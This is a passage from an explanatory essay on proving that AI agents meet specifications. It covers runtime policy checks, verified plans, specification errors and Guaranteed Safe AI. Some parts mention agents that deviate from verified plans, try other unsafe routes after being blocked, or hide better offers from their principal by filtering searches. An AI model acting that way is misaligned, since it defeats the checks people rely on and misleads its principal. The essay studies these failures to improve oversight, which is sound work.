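- the plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end;
- every path through the plan obeys the written policies.

If the verifier finds a fault, it sends a description to the language model, which can then revise the plan. The experiments allowed up to eight revisions. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The policy requires the agent to check that none of the flights has been flown and that the booking is less than 24 hours old. The plan checks only the age of the booking, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tools.

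A check on the whole plan can also enforce what an agent must do after an action. One of the policies requires an agent that has written to a file to read it back. A check on the write alone can't establish that the agent will do this, but Dafny can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes the read.

However, the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so the system also checks each call at runtime. It blocks any call that would violate a policy and sends the agent back to the plan to find another route. If no plan passes all the checks in time, the agent uses the best one it has and relies on the runtime check to block any remaining violations.

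He and colleagues tried this on 207 tasks with four language models, all older than today's best. The tasks came from airline customer service (50), retail customer service (114) and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents (43). They compared it with an unprotected agent and three other runtime checks. This table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without violating a policy, first for the best of these alternatives and then for SOTERIA:

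| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 46 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

SOTERIA had no violations, but this is less impressive than it looks because the formal policies that blocked calls also defined what counted as a violation. He et al. also corrected some of these policies and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence that the system helps.

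Most of the improvement in compliance came from the runtime check, so a proof about a plan is of limited use if nothing makes the agent follow it. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans, 10 with verified plans, 12 with a library of reusable sub-plans added, and zero with the runtime check added. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 27, 24, 22 and zero.

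Blocking also lowers task completion. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30% of tasks without protection, counting those in which it committed violations, but only 19% with SOTERIA. Planning raised that model's average cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the system made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

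### Checking rules or probabilities at run time

Many systems check one action at a time, with neither a proof nor a verified plan. A rule-based check compares the action with conditions that someone has written in advance. A probabilistic check estimates how likely a violation is. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, systematically reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models. These are some of the effects they found:

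| System | Kind of check | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules for each action | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents |
| Agent-C | Rules about the order of actions | Raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ProbGuard | Probability of a later violation, learned from earlier runs | Reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, while they completed 80% of their tasks |

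ProbGuard's advantage is that it can warn before anything goes wrong. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without raising false alarms. But it needs records of earlier runs in the same setting, and its guarantees are only probabilistic.

Dantas and colleagues have little confidence in these figures. They rated the evidence for the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research, and gave seven of them the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Those seven include the claims about full compliance through runtime rules and about ProbGuard's early warnings. The two claims rated higher do not concern runtime checks. A repeat of the review's search found ten eligible papers that it had missed.

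Such figures can vary widely. When He and colleagues compared AgentSpec with their own system, the share of tasks without a violation under AgentSpec ranged from 46.5% to 93%, depending on the benchmark and the language model.

Even if a check blocks nearly every unsafe action, the agent may not do useful work. In one study in the review, a runtime check stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents tried other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential finding in the field, but rate its certainty "Very Low". It comes from a single study of two small open-weight models on one benchmark of transactions. We also can't tell from these two percentages how many tasks such small models would have completed without blocking.

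Other systems did better, perhaps because they gave the agent a way to continue after a block. Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one, and with it GPT-5 completed 70.6% of tasks, up from 66.1%. SOTERIA sends a blocked agent back to its plan.

A probabilistic check might also provide a guarantee instead of an estimate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider calculating an upper bound at run time on the probability of violating a given safety specification. The system could then block an action if the bound exceeded a set threshold. This threshold would have to be lower for an agent that acts often, because small risks add up.

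### Two bookings that both satisfy the contract

All these checks keep an agent within bounds, but none of them shows that it picks the option its principal likes best. Suppose that another hotel, the Linden, also has a room for the family's first night:

| | Aurora | Linden |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €900 | €500 |
| Recorded rating | 8 | 9 |
| Within the €2,000 budget | yes | yes |
| Rated at least 7 | yes | yes |
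| Pays the agency a commission | yes | no |

The agent can prove that either booking satisfies the contract, so the Airlock would let it book the Aurora even though the family prefers the Linden. An agent that booked nothing for 30 days would also satisfy all three clauses.

The family could try to turn its preferences into another clause:

> For every hotel h the agent booked, the list of offers for that night at the time of booking contained no hotel h′ such that h′ ≻ h.

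With the Linden on the list, the agent could no longer prove that booking the Aurora was allowed. The words "when the agent booked h" are necessary because clauses must hold at every moment. Without them, the agent would breach the contract if a better offer appeared the next day.

But a dishonest agent could search only for hotels that pay a commission, so the Linden would never appear on the list. To prevent this, the contract would have to include a tool that collects offers from an agreed set of websites, whatever the agent asks for.

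Comparing hotels one night at a time can also go wrong, because an expensive first night leaves less money for the other nights. The clause would need a ranking of whole trips.

### Policies that are probably close to the best

A few results do concern how good an agent's choices are. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Berdoz and Wattenhofer study an agent that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. They combine people's utilities into a single measure of welfare and call an agent aligned if it always maximises the expected total, with later welfare counting for less. A society with only one member is the case of an agent with a single principal.

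Since nobody can achieve this exactly, they relax the requirement. For a policy π, let W^π(s) be the expected total welfare from state s. The policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, for any given state s:

> W^π(s) ≥ max W(s) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here max W(s) is the highest total any policy can achieve from s. This resembles Brown and colleagues' condition for alignment to within ε, but allows a small chance δ of failure.

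Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such policies exist by constructing one. For each action, the agent uses a model of the world to sample possible results and asks a group of people how they would value them. It repeats this for the steps that might follow, then takes the action with the highest estimated total. The theorem requires the model to be accurate enough:

> d < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8 ΔU²)

The quantity d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, for the state and action the model predicts worst. ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility at one step, and γ is the discount factor.

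This requires an extremely accurate model and a great deal of computation. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the total can be at most 10. With ε set to 1, a tenth of that maximum, d must be below 0.000000125. If a meeting has exactly a 50% chance of moving, the model must estimate that chance at between about 49.975% and 50.025%. Even with a perfect model, the version of the algorithm in the proof would look at least 64 steps ahead and sample over 700 million results for each action it considers.

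The theorem also assumes that:

- everyone's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and never change;
- people can judge an entire future state of society when asked about it;
- the agent has a finite list of actions.

Nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly without already knowing the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be the primary tool for social decisions.

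They suggest using the same estimates to restrict some other agent, such as one built on a language model. This is called masking, because it hides unsafe actions from the agent. Let Q be the estimated total welfare if the agent takes an action and the best possible policy takes over afterwards. The action remains available only if:

> Q ≥ U_max + γω + α

U_max is the highest possible utility at one step, ω is the lowest future welfare that society would accept, and α is a margin for errors in the estimate. The step itself can contribute at most U_max to the total, so later steps must contribute at least γω. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy could still achieve ω on average after every action that passes. If no action passes, the agent stops.

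Masking works with any model of the world, but a less accurate model needs a larger α. In the same example, let ω be 5, half the maximum. The threshold is then 5.5 + α, and no estimate can exceed 10. If the model misestimates a 50% chance by 2.25 percentage points, α is at least 4.5, and the agent can't do anything.

The guarantee covers what the best policy could still achieve, but the masked agent still makes its own choices among the remaining actions. Masking is meant to rule out disasters, and overpaying for a hotel is not a disaster, so a masked travel agent that could book the Linden would normally still be free to book the Aurora.

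## Does the proved statement say what the principal wants?

The travel contract lets the agent book the Aurora because no clause mentions that the family prefers better and cheaper hotels. A proof by any method covers only what someone wrote down, which may not be enough to secure what the principal wants.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an inadequate specification. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification is missing a requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. A verifier would approve the program because it checks the program against the specification, not the original request.

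### Why the proof can't settle the question

Let B be the agent's behaviour, S the set of behaviours that meet the specification, and W the set of behaviours that the principal would accept. The argument from proof to delegation then has this form:

> Proved: B is in S.
>
> Adequacy: everything in S is also in W.
>
> Conclusion: B is in W.

The proof establishes only the first line. No proof about B and S can establish the second, because W exists in the principal's head and not in the formal language. The principal could write a formal version of W, called W′, and a theorem prover might then show that everything in S is in W′. But somebody would still have to judge whether everything in W′ is in W.

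Suppose two principals both specify "buy the cheapest ticket that arrives on time". One doesn't mind changing trains at midnight, but the other would pay €30 to avoid it. The same proof shows that an agent meets the specification for both, yet the specification is adequate only for the first principal. Examining the proof can't reveal this, because it contains nothing about either principal's preference on changing trains.

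Logic can expose some bad specifications. A prover may find that no agent can meet a specification, as with circular preferences, or that every agent meets it and so it rules nothing out. Most mistaken specifications allow some agents and exclude others, so these checks don't catch them.

### A definition of alignment with an implication reversed

*From Axioms to Algorithms*, the 2025 paper that defines an AI system with aligned preferences in Lean, contains such a mistake. Its definition, AlignedAIPreferences, has two main clauses, one about deferring to humans and one about catastrophes.

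Write H(p, r) for "the human prefers p to r" and p ≽ q for "the AI ranks p at least as high as q", where p, q and r are lotteries. According to the explanatory text in the May 2025 version, the AI should prefer p to q if the human prefers p to everything to which they prefer q. In the Lean code, the implication runs the other way:

In the explanation, p ≽ q if H(q, r) implies H(p, r) for every r. The code reverses the implication, so that p ≽ q if H(p, r) implies H(q, r) for every r.

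In the code's version, if q does at least as well as p in every comparison the human makes, the AI must rank p at least as high as q.

To see the effect, suppose there are three outcomes: winning a car, winning some cash and a catastrophe. The definition also inherits the paper's faulty continuity axiom, which only complete indifference can satisfy, so assume that someone has corrected that axiom. Here are a human and two agents that all maximise expected utility:

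| | Human | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the car | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Utility of the cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of the catastrophe | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Meets the deference clause as coded | | yes | no |
| Meets the safety clause as coded | | yes | yes |

Let p be the cash and q the car. If the human likes something less than the cash, they also like it less than the car, so the clause requires the AI to rank the cash at least as high as the car. Agent 1 meets this requirement, but agent 2, which has exactly the human's utilities, does not. If p is instead the catastrophe, the clause requires the AI to rank it at least as high as the car.

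The same holds for every pair of lotteries p and q. If q has at least as much expected utility as p for the human, the AI must rank p at least as high as q. For this human, the only agents that can comply are those that exactly reverse the human's ranking and those that are indifferent between all lotteries.

The safety clause should exclude agent 1. The explanation given for the clause is that if a lottery p carries any chance of catastrophe, the AI must prefer some other lottery to p. But the code requires only that some lottery q satisfy q ≽ p, and p itself qualifies, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. Agent 1 therefore meets the whole definition, even though it would choose a guaranteed catastrophe over a car.

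We can easily repair both clauses by reversing the implication in the first and requiring q to be strictly better than p in the second. Agent 1 then fails both clauses and agent 2 passes. In this example, the repaired clauses allow only agents that rank lotteries exactly as the human does.

Two gaps remain. The first is that the definition includes the human's preferences as a field, so whoever applies the definition to a particular AI also supplies those preferences. A developer could enter the AI's own ranking there, and the repaired deference clause would hold automatically. An agent that values the cash at 1, the catastrophe at 0.9 and the car at 0 would pass this way. The remedy is to specify the human's preferences before anyone proves anything about the AI.

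The other gap is that the definition covers only how the AI ranks lotteries, so an agent with the human's ranking but a faulty purchasing routine would satisfy the definition. It also needs to require that the AI choose according to its ranking.

### An assumption that makes everything provable

The same paper also covers systems that learn what people want from comparisons. It defines a "reward model" as a utility function together with a preference relation. It then assumes, as an axiom, that the relation is complete and transitive if three conditions hold:

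- The data contain at least one comparison.
- No comparison also appears in the opposite order.
- The reward model agrees with every comparison in the data.

By default, the code defines the preference relation by comparing expected utilities. The relation is then complete and transitive whatever the data, so the axiom is true but unnecessary. But Lean lets the user replace the default relation.

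Suppose the data consist of one comparison, "a is preferred to b", and someone replaces the default with a relation that holds for the pair (a, b) and no other. All three conditions are met, but the relation isn't complete, because b doesn't count as at least as good as itself. The axiom implies that the relation is complete. Lean can prove anything from this contradiction, including that agent 1 is harmless, so a theorem that relies on this axiom provides no evidence.

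A function meant to construct a utility function from preferences returns 0 for every outcome. The paper labels it a placeholder. Lean accepts it because its declared type requires only that it return a number for each outcome, not that these numbers represent the preferences. A reader who relied on the function's name would think Lean had checked much more than it had.

None of these problems affects the paper's main result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whose proof uses neither the definition of alignment nor the axiom about learning. The error in the continuity axiom does affect the printed version. The classical theorem is sound, and *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) had already formalised it in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

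### How well do language models translate wishes into logic?

Few principals can write Lean, so many will ask a language model to turn their wishes into a specification. The specification may be syntactically valid but have a different meaning from what the principal meant.

The best-known figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL. This language states a planning problem by listing the objects, starting state, goal and sometimes a quantity to minimise or maximise. According to Dantas and colleagues, 96.1% of the problems OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% matched the description. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

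Those figures are out of date, because GPT-4o is several generations old. They also come from a narrow benchmark. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains and supplies the rules of each.

Newer language models are far better at producing plans that work. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets of planning tasks and over 90% in the fourth. But a successful plan doesn't show that the translation was faithful. If a principal wants the fastest delivery and the translation minimises fuel instead, a planner can still find a plan that delivers everything.

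Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured the two things separately. Their system accepted a translation only if:

- it was valid PDDL;
- it used the domain's vocabulary correctly;
- a planner could solve it;
- a separate program confirmed the plan;
- a language model judged that it matched the description.

If a translation failed, the system returned the faults to the language model, which had up to three attempts in all. The researchers then compared the results with reference translations that the system had not seen.

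Acceptance and agreement with the reference often differed substantially. Most experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, but runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Acceptance was often high, while agreement varied more, especially for problems involving time and quantities. All of those problems specified something to minimise or maximise, which is the part of a PDDL problem that ranks successful plans. Some disagreements may be harmless, because for many domains Rosa and colleagues could compare only the structure of two translations, and problems with different structures can have the same meaning.

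Results are much worse for TLA+, a language for describing how whole systems behave over time. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 language models on a benchmark built from 205 specifications. At most 26.6% of the outputs were grammatical, and at most 8.6% were correct. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues found that the strongest model they tested was correct 16% of the time. This rose to 26% when they told it which names the specification should use, so part of the measured failure comes from mismatched names.

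At the other extreme, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models informal goals written by video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. The models had to translate only the goals, because the domain was already formalised. The principal of a ticket-buying agent is in a similar position if an expert has already defined fares, dates and changes. A principal who wants a formal account of everything an assistant may do with their email is closer to the TLA+ case.

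Even 96% would be a poor success rate for specifications, because a mistake in one affects every action the agent takes under it.

### What the contract leaves out

A perfect translation of the principal's words may still be inadequate, because nobody states everything they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists and legal scholars have long studied. Contracts between people usually don't, and perhaps can't, specify what to do in every contingency. An AI's reward function is similarly incomplete if it omits some of what its designers, its users or other affected people value.

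Human contracts work despite their gaps because laws, customs and shared understanding help fill them. A human assistant told to buy the cheapest ticket knows that the boss doesn't want to spend half the night on a platform. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can draw on laws, customs and shared understanding to interpret an incomplete contract, as people do. An agent with a formal specification lacks this knowledge unless someone puts it into the specification.

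Omissions from a specification do more harm when the agent optimises. Suppose ten tickets for a journey are on sale. Nine cost between €45 and €60, and the tenth costs €40 but involves a change at midnight, which the principal would pay €30 to avoid. The tenth ticket is therefore as bad for the principal as one costing €70, which makes it the worst of the ten. But the specification ranks tickets only by price, so an agent that provably follows it would always buy the tenth ticket, while an agent that picked at random would buy it a tenth of the time.

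Sellers lower the price of things that buyers dislike, so the cheapest ticket is likely to have some drawback. If the principal amends the specification to exclude midnight connections, the next-cheapest ticket may be from a station an hour out of town.

An upper limit on spending is less vulnerable to this problem than a ranking. If the principal specifies only that a ticket must cost at most €60, the agent may still choose the midnight change, but the limit doesn't favour that choice as a ranking by price does. This is one reason to prefer proofs about limits when much of what matters is hard to write down, although proving that the agent stays within a limit doesn't prove that it chooses well.

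The argument is also weaker when the agent can do little harm. After one bad night, the ticket buyer's principal can add a line about midnight changes. If an action is irreversible and the stakes are high, the principal may not get a chance to correct the first omission. People who want proof for such actions can reply that testers also have to decide what counts as a good result, and can omit the same things. But a tester who watches the agent buy a ticket with a midnight change may notice that something is wrong, even if the written criteria don't mention it.

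### Ways to check a specification

Principals can avoid some mistakes by reusing specifications that others have examined. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcing a contract's clauses can't correct an agreement whose content is wrong. But they point out that many contracts concern recurring operations, such as payments, bookings and access to documents, so experts can review a template once and many principals can use it. The travel contract relies on a language model's ratings because no formula captures whether a hotel suits a family. The family still has to judge whether the model's standards match its own.

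Restricted languages work similarly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in a structured language into temporal logic. FRET can also pass the result to other programs that check whether any system could meet the requirements, which would expose contradictory ones. But whoever writes the requirements still has to express the wish in the structured language, and may leave something out.

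A second way is to test the specification on cases with known answers. Whoever wrote the Lean definition could have tried it on an agent with the human's own utilities, which should pass, and on one with the opposite utilities, which should fail. Both tests would have given the wrong result. For the sorting program, testing the specification on an empty output would have revealed the mistake. Such tests are easy to run because they don't involve the real agent, but they reveal only the mistakes the tester thinks to look for.

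A third way is to prove consequences that the principal expects. For example, a correct definition of alignment should imply that if the human prefers the cash to the catastrophe, so does the AI. This cannot be proved from the Lean definition, because agent 1 is a counterexample. Such a consequence covers every agent rather than two test cases. It is also easier for a principal to judge than the definition, because it concerns a choice they can picture. The smart home that refused to turn on its lights during a fire failed this kind of check.

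### Translating the specification back into English

A principal who can't read the formal language can ask for a translation back into English. But a translator who knows what the specification is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. In the appendix to *From Axioms to Algorithms*, for example, the English explanation of the deference clause matches the intended meaning rather than the code beside it.

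Amster and colleagues therefore divide the work between two language models. The first translates the specification into English without access to the original request, and the second compares this translation with the request without access to the specification. In one example, the request was to remove the front element from an array. The first model's translation described an array without its last element, and the second model flagged the discrepancy.

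They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages: Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Dafny. Many benchmarks of this kind create faulty examples by editing correct ones, so a model can score well just by spotting edits. To prevent this, they edited about a third of the pairs without changing the meaning. All 182 faulty pairs in the Dafny set still passed Dafny's verifier.

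The score is the average of two percentages, the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. These are the scores for three methods:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
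| Translation back into English, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The advantage may shrink as language models improve. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the two-step method raised the weakest model's score by up to 27 points but did not help the strongest model.

For a principal, accepting a faulty specification is usually worse than rejecting a good one, but the average score does not reflect this difference. On Lean, the two-step method rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list rejected 95.9%. The two-step method scored higher overall because it accepted more of the faithful statements. A cautious principal could require a specification to pass both checks.

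On Dafny, the two-step method rejected 94.5% of the faulty specifications and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. If a language model gets one specification in four wrong, and the method works as well on that model's specifications as it did on the benchmark, about 2% of those that pass would be faulty. If the model gets three in four wrong, about 15% would be. The check is therefore most useful when the translation is already fairly good. It compares the specification only with the written request, so it can't detect that the principal forgot to mention midnight changes.

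### Asking the principal

Software can uncover some omissions by asking the user questions. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, in which a language model asks the user about ambiguous requirements while writing the specification. An agent can also ask later, as the ticket buyer does. But if the specification ranks tickets by price alone, there is always a cheapest ticket, so the specification gives the agent no reason to ask about midnight changes.

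Principals may also approve a description of their preferences too readily. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied 12 people in the UK who each helped design an agent to represent their preferences about household energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview, each participant corrected the description, answered three questions about energy and then saw how the agent had answered them. If the answers differed too much, the description was revised and the agent tried again.

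Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. Fell then compared the participants' answers to new questions with the agents' answers. Some agents took the same side as their principal on every question, and others on almost none. The agents never chose "neither", although some participants did, and the agents resembled one another more than the participants did. They agreed with their principals best on questions where most people gave the same answer and the personal description therefore mattered least.

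One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable energy is available. Whenever an agent and its principal disagreed, the agent was in favour and the principal was against. The agents cited the benefits for the electricity grid, while the principals worried about needing the car in a hurry. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents relied on general principles.

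Correcting an agent on one question could also mislead it on the next. One participant opposed a social tariff (cheaper energy for people who struggle with their bills), and the agent's description was changed to reflect this. The agent then opposed a new proposal that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about it.

Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw their agents improve on a few questions. They may also have mistaken general statements for personal ones, and may have wanted the agents they helped make to succeed. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. These participants did agree with their agents, but partly because they had adopted the agents' answers.

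The study was small, used only one language model and had no formal specifications or proofs. The topics were unfamiliar, and people often answer such questions differently from one day to the next, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. Even so, the study gives principals a reason to be careful about approving a specification after seeing it work on a few examples. It is safer for them to write down their choices in some new situations before looking at what the specification requires.

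## How far do proofs hold in the world, compared with tests?

A specification that captures exactly what the principal wants still protects them only if the model describes the world correctly. The ticket buyer's proof, for example, depends on an accurate calendar.

In 1985, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that a proof relates a system only to its model and can't show that the model fits the world. Ciliberto and colleagues, who designed the family's travel contract, therefore state this fit as a separate assumption, which they call fidelity.

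### What the payment provider has to do

Let w be the state of the world, including what hotels have really charged, and let s be the state of the contract's records. Write ρ(w, s) if the records validly describe the world. They don't have to be exact. A recorded cost of "at most €900" is valid if the hotel charged €850. Fidelity is the assumption that:

> ρ(w, s) is true when the contract starts, and nothing that happens while the contract runs makes it false.

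Whether this is plausible depends on what the records mean. If a hotel confirms a family's booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" is still true, but "the family has a room" is not. Checking that the confirmation came from the hotel doesn't show that the family still has a room, because the hotel could have cancelled later.

Ciliberto and colleagues work through the case of a budget. The Airlock, the program that checks the agent's proofs, keeps a ledger. Before each payment, it records the payee and a spending limit. Only then does it ask a payment provider to issue something like a single-use virtual card with that limit. For payment j, let rⱼ be the limit in the ledger, uⱼ the limit on the card and aⱼ the amount the merchant has charged. The records describe the world if, for every payment:

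> aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total recorded. The contract keeps the total recorded within the budget, so the total charged is within the budget too.

The order of the steps matters because if the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the ledger would omit cards already in use, and the agent could "prove" that it had money left when it didn't.

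The Airlock's own code ensures that uⱼ ≤ rⱼ, and a programmer can verify that code. But no proof about the Airlock can establish that aⱼ ≤ uⱼ, because that depends on the provider refusing any charge without a card and any charge above a card's limit, including fees and repeated charges.

Suppose the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 10%. The family's three nights cost €900, €500 and €500, so the ledger shows €1,900, below the budget of €2,000, but the hotels could charge €2,090. Recording each limit with the tolerance added fixes this. The first two nights then take up €1,540 and the third would add €550, so the agent can no longer prove that the third night fits the budget. But somebody first has to find out about the tolerance, by reading the provider's terms or by trying to overcharge a card.

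### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of powerful AI systems to give guarantees of this kind. Their approach uses a world model to describe how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification to describe which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to produce evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

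They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Each component can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possibilities by how much safety they would provide:

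| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Judgments of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
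| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Logic, with some concepts learned by a neural network | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Written by AI from parts that people have audited | The same, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
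| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting with the likeliest failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unsearched |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. The ticket buyer's eight-case proof would reach level 10, because anyone can read it in a minute. But its specification is at level 3, and its model of calendars and ticket sites is at level 3 at best. A better proof wouldn't improve the specification or the model.

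Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, an agent that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the world with a probability of at least:

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the calendar or the ticket site gives the agent false information once in 1,000 bookings. Over 1,000 bookings, the guarantee falls to 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate, ε, of about one in 100,000. The principal can learn ε only by observing the calendar and the site, and by the rule of three, establishing a rate that low would take about 300,000 checks without an error.

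The proof has therefore replaced tests of the agent with tests of its surroundings. This can still be worthwhile, because a calendar doesn't behave differently when it is being checked, and if the agent can't interfere with the calendar, the same checks will work for the next agent. But a principal who needs a very low failure rate still needs a great deal of evidence.

### Can anyone model people, viruses and networks?

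The best-known criticism of this programme comes from Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof applies to symbols, so a guarantee about the world requires a model of the world and data about its present state.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve people, living things or open networks, so a strong guarantee against them requires precise models of these.
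3. Nobody has such models or such data, or will have them soon.
4. AI won't supply them in time.
5. Therefore, nobody will soon have strong proofs against the most serious threats.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The data for such a simulation of the body are also missing. Google's researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

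On the fourth premise, Dickson argues that an AI as good as human experts would only add more expert labour to problems that experts have already worked on for millions of hours. This premise looks like the weakest, given how quickly AI has improved since 2024. But an AI that reasons better would still need measurements, and nobody can scan the brain of everyone who might read an agent's message.

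Replies to Dickson mostly attack the second premise. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be accurate but not exact. A model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is true, a proof can rely on that limit even if the exact temperature is unknown. The payment ledger likewise allows for any charge up to the card's limit and doesn't predict what the hotel will charge. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

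Keeping the range narrow enough is difficult. If the model allows for any response to a message, it is certainly accurate, but no message is provably harmless, so the agent can't write to anyone. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anybody could set such bounds on human psychology. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their system, where a model that allows for too many effects can make the Airlock reject every call. Cautious bounds seem to work best where something already restricts what can happen, as a card limit does, but nothing comparable restricts how people respond to a persuasive message.

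Another reply is to prove something narrower. A reader of Dickson's post objected that the proposals don't require a machine that recognises all harmful DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine would need to compare sequences with a list rather than simulate a body. This narrower proof is much more realistic, but it would not cover a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

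Dickson's own example of successful verification is also narrow. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

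Ammann also recommends monitoring the assumptions while the system runs. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this representation is, but a monitor could compare the ball's real path with the predicted one and, if they differed too much, hand control to a simpler, more cautious program. The verifier would then only have to show that, over the next few steps, the backup could still take over safely, rather than that the main program will always be safe.

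Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. Another commenter on Ammann's post overlooks this, supporting monitoring but arguing that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Engineers can prove that an aircraft's controls work below a certain speed and still want an alarm for exceeding it. A better objection is that monitoring only helps if the warning comes before the harm and there is something safe to fall back on. The ticket buyer can compare the calendar with the latest emails and ask the principal if they conflict, but an agent that has already sent a harmful message has no safe fallback.

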